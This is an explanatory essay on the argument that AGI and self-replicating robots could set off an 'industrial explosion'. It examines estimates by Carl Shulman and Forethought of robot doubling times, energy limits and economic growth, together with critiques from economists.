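# The post-AGI industrial explosion: Carl Shulman, Forethought and the case for rapid machine-driven growth

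## What an industrial explosion is and who argues for it

An industrial explosion is a rapid and sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production that could follow once machines can build more machines without human labour. AI systems would run the mines, power plants and factories, robots would do the manual work in them, and much of the output would be more robots and factories. Production would no longer be limited by the time people take to grow up, train and take jobs, so it could in principle keep doubling until energy or raw materials ran short. The idea presupposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work skilled humans do. World output now takes a couple of decades to double, but proponents expect doublings every few years at first, and faster ones later.

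### The people and the texts

Much of the argument comes from Carl Shulman, a Canadian researcher who trained in philosophy and law and has thought about the effects of advanced AI for about twenty years. He keeps a low profile, and his views on this subject are recorded mainly in long interviews. The first, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, lasted eight hours and came out in two parts in June 2023, beginning with *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman was then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a large funder of work on AI risk. In June 2024, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him for another six hours and raised a series of objections. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* covers the economics.

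Shulman now has a financial interest in rapid AI progress. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that he had become director of research at Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in 2024 to invest on the expectation of AGI. He still held that post in April 2026 and owned between 25 and 50 per cent of the management firm, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a profile that draws on the fund's regulatory filing. The fund had to sell most of its public holdings in a liquidity crisis in July 2026 but still manages more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). Shulman gave the 2023 interviews, which contain the core of the argument, before the fund existed.

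The other main source is Forethought, a research group whose members include William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, places the industrial explosion within a wider account of how AI might change the pace of history. Moorhouse also commented on drafts of Forethought's more detailed research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025). Forethought calls this note rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions, a warning that applies to most of the numbers in it.

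### Three explosions and their order

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three processes. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability once AI does the work of improving AI. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the overall rate of technological progress, driven by AI research labour. The industrial explosion comes last because it needs robots good enough to replace human manual labour, which they expect the technology explosion to supply. They use industrial growth to mean growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, and GDP need not rise as much. Farming in the United States, for example, became vastly more productive after 1900 but now makes up less than one per cent of the country's GDP.

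The order depends largely on how quickly an improvement can spread. Shulman pointed out to Patel that a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards, whereas better AI software can run at once on every chip already installed, so he expects software to come first. Robots spread more slowly still. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run millions of copies in parallel, but Forethought estimates that a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build its first few million. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Forethought estimates that computation per dollar doubles in about two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms in a year or less, and guesses that robot technology takes one to four years.

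Physical work should also be harder to automate than office and research work, which leaves behind documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from. Data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Forethought therefore describes a first stage in which people still do the manual work and AI directs them, perhaps through phones that watch each worker and give advice in real time. Fully autonomous factories come next, and very small machines that build things at the atomic scale come last. Strictly speaking, the industrial explosion begins only in the second stage, because the supply of human workers still limits growth in the first. Proponents expect a whole array of factories to replicate, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than a single robot copying itself.

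The sequence is not strict. Forethought notes that some kinds of research may not speed up until an industrial explosion has begun, because they need large physical facilities for experiments. Industrial growth would also supply the power stations and chip plants needed for more AI.

### Shulman's input-output method

A loop in which AI improves AI might accelerate or fizzle out. To tell which, Shulman compares how fast a field's output grows with how fast its inputs must grow to sustain that growth. His main example uses data from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period the paper covers, the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold, while the research labour needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. Many readers took the second number as a sign that progress was getting steadily harder and would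 eventually stop.

Shulman draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The millionfold increase in computing is about 20 doublings, and the 18-fold increase in research labour is a little over four, so each doubling of computing required only about 16 per cent more researchers. Extra computing does not supply those researchers if they are human. If AI does the research, though, twice the computing means roughly twice the researchers. A small part of that increase offsets the growing difficulty of the work and the rest speeds it up, so the next doubling arrives sooner than the last.

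In the crudest version, where research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, each doubling would take about 58 per cent as long as the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into less than two and a half times the length of the first, which is impossible. Shulman acknowledged that physical limits eventually prevent further improvement and that any other input the process needs becomes a bottleneck. He also thought that the ratio for hardware had already fallen somewhat from its historical four or five. His method shows that diminishing returns in research were historically too weak to stop the loop, but not how far the loop would run.

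Shulman argues that the loop starts to matter when AI raises researchers' effective productivity by 50 or 100 per cent, so that software gains which used to take eight months take four. By comparison, Xerox's office machines may have raised productivity by 0.1 per cent, including at Xerox, without setting off explosive growth in office machines. AI can provide the larger boost while it still has obvious weaknesses, and Shulman expects the explosion to be far advanced by the time it has none. Chip factories already produced tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year in 2023. If each chip could do the work of 40 or more of the field's existing employees, the workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

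MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same test to software alone, where each doubling of research effort must at least double performance. They put the chance of a self-accelerating loop at roughly even. Physical industry should pass the test more easily. Twice as many factories and robots can make twice as many products, and with any gain in efficiency they can make more than twice as many, until natural resources run short. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for industry than for software.

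### A century of progress in a decade

To get from more AI researchers to more technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = αS^λA^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ, set at 0.75, reflects that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. β, set at 2.4, reflects that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a given effort to about a fifth. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who studied the period from 1930 to 2015.

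On these values, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year, close to the historical average, produces steady technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). A "century in a decade" means a hundred years' worth of growth at that rate within ten years, so progress must run ten times as fast. To speed up tenfold immediately, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold. To hold the new pace, it must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or another 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is a little over 600-fold. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year, for a total increase nearer a thousandfold.

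AI researchers might multiply at that rate, though human researchers never could. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the computing available to run models grew 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario begins when AI matches the whole human research effort. It assumes that a lack of power stops training runs from growing further, that no software feedback loop appears, and that the remaining trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold over a decade. They calculate that technology would end the decade at around 50 times its starting level, the equivalent of more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

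One objection is that research requires experiments as well as thought. Drug trials take time, and laboratories and pilot plants cost money. If the capacity to run experiments does not grow along with the number of AI researchers, extra thinking should become less and less useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, but they do not think it would prevent a century of progress in a decade. They argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could account for much of the advance even if medicine stood still. Where experiments are the constraint, they add, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI researchers would also have advantages that no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

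They also quantify the concession. If thinking accounts for 70 per cent of research input, in line with labour's share of research spending, and the physical side does not grow, the initial jump in cognitive effort must be 3.7 times larger and its later growth about 43 per cent faster. To be safe, they raise the total requirement from a thousandfold to ten thousandfold. They then compare this with a conservative projection, which is ten billion in their text but ten million in their table. The smaller figure is still a thousand times the requirement, so the slip does not change the conclusion, but the margin is much smaller than the text suggests.

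The strength of this argument depends on the form of the equation. The 70 per cent version assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher version, in which researchers do the most easily divided tasks first and each further doubling of researchers adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-millionfold increase in research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. That is just above the 15 per cent they need, and the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of discovery. They concede that the case is no longer clear on this model. Their overall judgement that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not therefore depends on the belief that research is less serial than the harsher model implies.

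### The premise about human labour

Fast research is not enough for an industrial explosion, which also requires machines that can do the work of people. Machines have already taken over many manufacturing tasks, yet the stock of machines has never grown explosively. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is because human labour has always complemented machines. A factory owner who keeps buying equipment eventually runs out of people to operate it. In economists' textbook production function, with capital earning around a quarter of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 19 per cent. If the machines could also do the workers' part, doubling them would double output, and the owner could use the proceeds to double them again.

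Shulman made a similar argument when Wiblin asked why decades of better computers had not raised economic growth. People once earned their living as "computers", doing arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but the economy did not gain billions of times those people's wages, because extra arithmetic is of little use when the rest of the economy stays the same. Doubling a country's population, by contrast, increases every kind of work, so output roughly doubles or better once buildings and equipment have caught up. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a doubling of computing had historically brought the computer industry perhaps a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or beyond as AI becomes able to do more of the economy's tasks.

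The argument depends on AGI replacing people in mental work and dextrous robots replacing them in manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. They think that controlling robots well is mainly a matter of better AI, and they expect mass production to lower costs. They also accept that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the explosion would start fairly gradually.

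Opinions differ on how soon the premise might hold. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo said there was a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects robots in 2027 to be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Such robots would still be far from able to run a mine or build a chip plant. The premise is also demanding, because it covers almost all the work in the chain from ore to finished robot. If some essential step still needed people, the number of people available for it would limit the whole chain, and each additional robot would add less than the one before.

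## How fast robots and factories could double

### AI directing human hands

In the first phase, AI directs people who still do the manual work, and Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three rough factors. Within a firm, the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instruction might double output per worker. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and better planning could bring the others closer to them. Office workers displaced by AI could also move into manual work, perhaps doubling the manual workforce. Together, these factors give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold gain within a few years.

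The third factor is the weakest. A commenter on Forethought's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many office workers would rather live on benefits than take factory jobs. Without the third factor, the gain is about sixfold. Another critic, David Manheim, thought the estimate might be too low because it is based on a bell curve of worker productivity, which rules out a few workers being many times better than average. Benjamin Todd replied that most studies find a bell curve, except in elite office jobs.

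Shulman gave Patel a similar figure. He thought that raising workers everywhere to rich-country productivity would multiply output five- or tenfold, but said this ignores the time needed to build tools for them. He would have many of these workers make robots. In 2023 the robot industry made a few hundred thousand industrial robots, while the car industry made more than 60 million cars. He said that, measured by mass, the same car plants could make a billion human-size robots a year. American industry took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War, and he expected a conversion managed by AI to be much faster. He thought robots would overtake human hands and feet in less than a year.

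However, mass is a poor guide to what a car plant could make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the parts a robot needs with the world's supply of each. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if humanoid makers bought every reducer now produced, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year.

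Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become truly useful and demand soars at the end of 2027. They think that three years later factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is a hundredth of Shulman's billion. Their forecast assumes human managers and leaves out robots that build robots, so it does not refute him, but it indicates how much AI direction would have to raise output to reach his figure.

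### From payback time to doubling time

Once robots do the manual work, growth depends on their doubling time, or how long a stock of robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce an equal stock. Shulman first compares a robot's price with the value of its work. A human factory worker might earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night could produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. If it cost $50,000, it would earn back its price in months. If its work were worth $250,000 a year, for example, that would take about ten weeks.

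This is a payback time, and Shulman told Patel that it would differ from the physical doubling time. A robot's earnings are high because human labour is expensive and robots are scarce, but they don't measure how long robots would take to make more robots and the factories that produce them. He therefore adjusts the cost of a robot. A manufacturer today spreads the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. An industry that doubled every year would have to build a new factory for a single year's output, which would raise the capital cost of each robot about tenfold.

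Shulman weighs this against the savings from mass production, better designs, expert supervision at every step and no longer having to pay most wages. He thinks these could cut costs tenfold or more, so that a $50,000 robot might cost $5,000 if factories still had ten years to pay for themselves. The two changes roughly cancel. He concludes that the doubling time would start below a year and fall to months.

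The tenfold increase follows from the accounting, but the tenfold saving is a judgement. In the worst case, where the robot's whole price is capital cost, a robot built with no savings would cost $500,000 and take two years to repay at $250,000 a year. Threefold savings would cut that to eight months. Shulman's estimate of "months" therefore depends on most of the savings he hopes for, and it still assumes that the robot's work is valued at human wages.

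MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the doubling time in two ways, from construction times and from earnings. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so, their number would grow 1.75-fold every two years and double in about 2.5 years. In the second estimate, a $100,000 robot that replaces $250,000 worth of labour a year and costs $25,000 a year to run would pay for itself in under six months. If its owners reinvested everything, the number of robots could double in the same time.

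MacAskill and Moorhouse state that the second estimate applies only if factory construction is not a bottleneck. High profits attract investors, but they alone cannot shorten a two-year building project to six months. The longer figure is therefore the better guide until construction speeds up.

Forethought's note compares the value of industrial equipment with the value of what it produces. US manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of capital and adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so it would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as its existing capital. Forethought adjusts this to about one year. The note mistakenly prints both sums in billions rather than trillions and inverts the formula, although its two-year answer fits the correct version. More seriously, the main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, while the appendix concludes that it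 would be "a few years". The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, and it assumes that all output goes into growth.

Forethought argues that the doubling time could be short because people would help build the first robots, existing factories could switch to making them, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But a new product can grow quickly by drawing on the rest of the economy. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output currently doubles every six months, faster than Forethought expects of self-replicating robots, though today's makers start from a tiny base and buy their parts, machines and labour from elsewhere.

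Wiblin raised this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview when Shulman cited the growth of Tesla and Amazon. Shulman answered that Tesla had to build real factories, and that it used too much of the world's battery supply to have just taken the batteries from other buyers. The reply is partly convincing, but the growth he cited was 30 to 50 per cent a year, a doubling roughly every two years.

Robots also wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, separate humanoids that human-run industry makes from humanoids that other humanoids help to make. The second process feeds on itself only if

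(r ÷ δ) × e^(Ka) > 1

Here r is the number of new robots that each existing robot produces in a year, δ is the share of robots that retire each year, and a is the size of the robot population in billions. K measures how much a larger population raises each robot's productivity. If K is zero and robots last five years, each must help produce at least one replacement in that time. To double the population in a year, each would have to produce about 0.9 robots a year. Zaccone and colleagues note that nobody yet has the production data needed to estimate r or K.

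### How doubling could accelerate

The doubling time would stay the same if the technology did. Forethought expects the doubling time to fall because of the experience curve, the pattern in which a product's cost drops by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. When robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

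It is unclear how many doublings of production it would take to halve the cost of robots. Forethought's sources give 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, 1 to 10 for chemicals and about 3 for the economy as a whole. From these figures, Forethought estimates 1 to 5 for robots.

The table below is an original illustration, not one from Forethought. The first doubling takes one year, and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor. That factor is chosen so that the growth rate doubles after the number of doublings in the first column. Thirty doublings multiply the stock about a billionfold.

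| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for first 10 doublings | Time for all 30 | Length of the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 11 hours |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 7.6 years | 7 days |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 13.1 years | 7 weeks |
| No acceleration | 10 years | 30 years | 1 year |

In the middle case, thirty doublings take 4.8 years, compared with thirty years if the pace stayed constant. The first ten take up most of the 4.8 years, so the total depends little on the extreme speeds at the end. If no doubling could take less than six weeks, the total would rise only to 6.7 years. The length of the first doubling matters much more, because every figure in the table scales with it. If it took three years, the middle case would take more than fourteen, so Forethought's wavering between "a year" and "a few years" has large consequences.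 Its decision to stop at five doublings, when several of its sources go to ten, also has a large effect.

The evidence for the curve is weak, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for robots. The one robot figure it lists, a halving of cost with each doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not supply the raw data. Some other figures measure something different. For example, the figure for Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, is only 0.2 doublings, but it is based on cumulative research spending instead of chips produced. Forethought assumes that robot research would double along with the number of robots.

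The extrapolation also spans a billionfold increase in the number of humanoid robots. Fewer than 100,000 had ever been built when Forethought wrote, and it calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion. Extending the experience curve that far cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days in Forethought's conservative case, a few hours in its median case and less than a second in its aggressive case. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the curve must stop holding at some point that the data do not reveal.

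Solar panels have one of the best long-term records of prices falling as production grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That growth covers only about five of the nine tenfold increases that Forethought needs, but the trend is still useful over a smaller range. If robot prices fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as solar prices have, a 100,000-fold increase in production would bring the price of a $100,000 robot down to about $2,500.

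Some readers thought the curve was too slow, because a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built. But learning ten times as much from each robot would give only a one-time speed-up, bringing the early gains sooner without making the curve steeper.

### What living things show

Forethought estimates the top speed by looking at organisms, which already replicate themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Forethought gives more weight to animals with brains because machines that rebuild an economy would need complex behaviour. It concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, and its 2026 podcast discusses the case for weekly doublings. One LessWrong reader objected that machines designed by a superintelligence should be able to beat evolution, so biology should set the minimum speed, not the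 maximum.

These examples prove that physical systems can copy themselves very quickly, but not that systems of steel, magnets and computer chips can. A fruit fly feeds on rotting fruit, in which a plant has already gathered the energy and materials, while a robot industry has to start with ore. Shulman similarly acknowledged to Patel that some bacteria can divide every 20 to 60 minutes, but only with abundant food and ideal conditions, and that the equipment to provide those conditions would take time to build. He chose not to base his own estimate on biological or atomic-scale machines.

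Wiblin pointed out that larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly, and that human populations grow by about 4 per cent a year at best. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than wild adults. People also need years of learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied immediately. These are good explanations for slow growth in animals, but an industrial economy has the further difficulty of reproducing many different materials and machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues more broadly that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult a particular technology, such as nanotechnology, would be to develop.

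### The slowest component

An industrial system doubles only when every essential part of it has doubled. Forethought accepts that a single type of equipment with a poor experience curve could slow the rest, but its calculation does not model this.

The time it takes to build factories may limit how fast robot production can grow. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money could build a factory in six to nine months in China but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operators. That many workers are easy to find, so the delay comes mostly from construction and from installing and testing equipment.

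Robot hands are another constraint. According to Denain and Rivière, most humanoids on sale can do little useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Their estimate of reducer supply assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Shulman also regards hands as the scarcest part of a robot. He argues that they are expensive partly because makers produce so few, and that makers produce few because the control software is poor. Some evidence supports him. The company Physical Intelligence has performed precise tasks with simple grippers, and Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, since reducers do not need the extreme precision of computer chips.

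Chip plants are harder to multiply. Shulman said that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, and ASML, which makes its most advanced machines, expand much more slowly than they could because they risk being left with idle plants if demand falls and need time to recruit and train skilled staff. Near-certain demand would remove that risk, and AI could supply the expertise. Engineers would also choose designs that are quick to build, even if they were less efficient over ten years. Past expansion may therefore understate what is possible, but Shulman's argument does not establish how quickly a chip plant could be built once both obstacles were gone.

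Shulman conceded that processes which take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as growing a crystal over days or waiting for metal to cool, could impose a real limit. Adding workers doesn't shorten these steps, although more crystals can grow side by side.

Energy equipment must also reproduce itself. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this is less than a year for the leading types and about two-thirds of a year for the best ones in sunny deserts. Rapid expansion lengthens it, because the energy used to build the panel factory also has to be recovered quickly. He expects further progress to shorten it to about a month, noting that the price of solar power has already fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1. A LessWrong reader argued that the energy payback time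 sets a minimum doubling time for any solar-powered factory that copies itself. Another replied that this is true of present panels but not of all possible ones, since duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles in days.

### Permits and public resistance

All these estimates assume that somebody is allowed to build. Wiblin observed that such growth could mean building thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, when the world now struggles to complete a dozen a year. Shulman replied that a larger robot workforce could carry out a larger building programme with no more difficulty per worker, and that not every country has to agree. Dubai grew very quickly because its rulers welcomed construction, and a government that could multiply its people's income a hundredfold would have a far stronger reason to do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that a single country willing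 to waive permits could soon have most of the world's industry.

Shulman thinks an automated economy would be harder to hold back than nuclear power, which regulation made uncompetitive in many countries despite its good safety record. France could not export cheap nuclear electricity to the whole world, and no country lost a war for lack of civilian reactors. An automated economy could sell its products abroad and would bring military power. But a haven for robot factories would depend on foreign suppliers at first, as Dubai did for workers, machinery and materials, and the suppliers' governments could slow it down by restricting exports.

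People might also choose to go slower. Wiblin suggested that after a few doublings they would be rich, unsettled by the pace of change and keen to protect what they had gained. Shulman has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum possible speed, and he said that even an enthusiast for growth might accept a doubling every year instead of every month. He doubts that governments would restrict growth much more tightly than that, because each would fear its rivals were still going ahead. Even with a limit of one doubling a year, industry could grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

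## How much wealth it could bring and who would share it

### The energy budget

A thousandfold expansion would bring industry close to the limit of the energy available on Earth, and Shulman uses that limit to estimate how rich people might become. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while people use on the order of 10^13 watts, or a few thousand watts each. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman supposes that an advanced economy could harvest 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight. Five per cent divided among 8 billion people is 1.25 million watts each, which he rounds to a million.

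A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines became as efficient, a million watts per person could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots for each person, but not both. Today's hardware is much less efficient. Shulman puts the H100, a leading AI chip when he spoke, close to a brain in computing speed, though it has less memory. It draws up to about 700 watts, so a million watts would run roughly 1,400 of them.

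Generating a million watts per person from solar power would require panels over about a sixth of the planet, an area larger than Asia and Africa combined. This assumes that an average square metre of Earth's surface receives around 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and that the panels are 45 per cent efficient, about twice as efficient as ordinary panels today. Shulman notes that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that a very rich society might choose to leave the oceans empty and move its most energy-intensive work off the planet.

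Living things capture only about 10^14 watts, and Wiblin asked why evolution had left so much energy unused. Shulman answered that most of the open ocean is effectively a desert, because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water and plants cannot cooperate to pump them back up. People can organise projects on that scale, and solar panels convert sunlight much more efficiently than leaves.

### Heat and minerals

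Shulman regards waste heat as the hardest limit to avoid. Solar panels mostly collect energy that the ground or sea would have absorbed anyway, but nuclear plants add new heat. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If fusion plants released half as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, Earth's temperature in kelvin would have to rise by about a tenth, or 25 to 30 °C, to shed it. By the same formula, supplying a million watts per person from fusion would warm Earth by about 4 °C, and the extra water vapour in warmer air would add to that. Shulman's budget is therefore close to Earth's limit unless nearly all of it is solar.

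Minerals could run short sooner. With current technology, a hundredfold rise in energy use might require 20 billion tons of copper, while known reserves and estimated resources total about 6.6 billion. That would support about a 33-fold rise, but Shulman's budget requires a rise of several hundredfold. He replies that better mining technology and more energy have always let miners turn to poorer ores, so predictions of shortages such as "peak oil" have not come true so far. Engineers can also replace copper with aluminium in much electrical wiring. Industry could not simply build hundreds of times more of today's equipment, but the copper figure is a poor guide to what redesigned equipment would need.

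### What the work would be worth

Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. At that wage, an AI that worked every hour of the year would do $876,000 worth of work, and 50,000 of them for each person on Earth would do about $44 billion worth per person. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion a year.

No one could have an income this large. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it comes to about three million times the world's present output. A price measures what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and a person's fifty-thousandth adviser is worth far less than the first. Extra thought also does little to solve some problems. Shulman guesses that a trillionfold larger economy might extend detailed weather forecasts by about a week. He argues that his case does not depend on solving such problems, because copying ordinary factories and skilled workers is enough to multiply output.

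Shulman expects relative prices to change enormously. If energy becomes a thousand times more plentiful and mental work millions of times more plentiful, an hour of a lawyer's time must become thousands of times cheaper relative to a slice of toast. People would spend more of their income on whatever had grown least, which he suggests would likely be housing, medicine and safety. The economist Philip Trammell illustrated the same effect to Patel in June 2026 with a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months.

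MacAskill and Moorhouse start with a more modest case, in which technology raises incomes by 1 per cent a year and so multiplies them by 2.7 over a century. They expect robot labour to add far more, enough to give everyone much longer healthy lives and a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. They also think abundance would favour cooperation and safety, because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth and could lose everything in a war. This reasoning works for people who want comfort, but much less well for governments that want to be stronger than their rivals, since growth cannot put every country ahead of the others.

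### Why most economists expect less

Most economists don't expect anything like this growth, and many point to Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and spending shifts to industries that improve slowly, such as education and health care. The slow industries then hold back growth in the whole economy.

The growth economist Charles Jones makes the strongest recent version of this case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He accepts that machines might eventually perform every task and that growth may well accelerate, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, to delay most of the gains. For example, people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a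 Conversable Economist summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. GDP would be multiplied by

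(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' initial share of GDP, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite amounts of some tasks produce only a finite gain. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. The table's first two rows are their examples, for all software and all mental work, and the last two extend the formula to larger shares.

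| Share of GDP automated | GDP multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Shulman gave 80,000 Hours almost the same example as the bottom row. He said that if the sector AI could not improve grew from 1 to 99 per cent of the economy, people's consumption should still have risen a hundredfold or more. That is correct if σ is 0.5 or higher, but at 0.3 the gain is only about sevenfold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody has measured for an economy like this one. The formula assumes that workers whose tasks machines take over do nothing else. If they moved into the remaining tasks, output there would rise and the total gain would be larger.

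Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always have a human worker. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that their model does not rule out explosive growth.

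The historical evidence behind the simulations is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. By that estimate, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

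### Shulman's replies

Shulman thinks many economists who reject explosive growth haven't accepted its premise, that AI could do the jobs humans do. They say that a company full of AI researchers would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs, but AGI could learn those jobs, as humans do. He has met capable economists who dismissed explosive growth, then turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many human jobs. Some later changed their minds. He suspects that economists have spent so long correcting false alarms about mass unemployment that they now distrust any talk of complete automation.

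He says computers have not sped up growth so far because they could do only a narrow range of tasks and, until recently, added very little thinking power to the world. If chipmakers produced 10 million H100s a year and each matched a human brain, the chips would add about 0.1 per cent a year to the world's 8 billion brains. The cost disease did not stop people from becoming vastly richer in earlier transformations, even as farming shrank to a small part of the economy. He argues that automating most of what remains should produce another large gain.

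Other economists think that people will always want some services from other people, and nannies have become a standard example. Shulman argues that a good robot nanny would be available day and night, know more about children than any human, never lose its temper and provide medical care in an emergency. Human nannies would also become extremely expensive, because in a world where everyone is rich they would want a great deal of money to give up their leisure, and few parents would pay that much for worse care. He points out that billionaires could already hire one another as waiters but do not.

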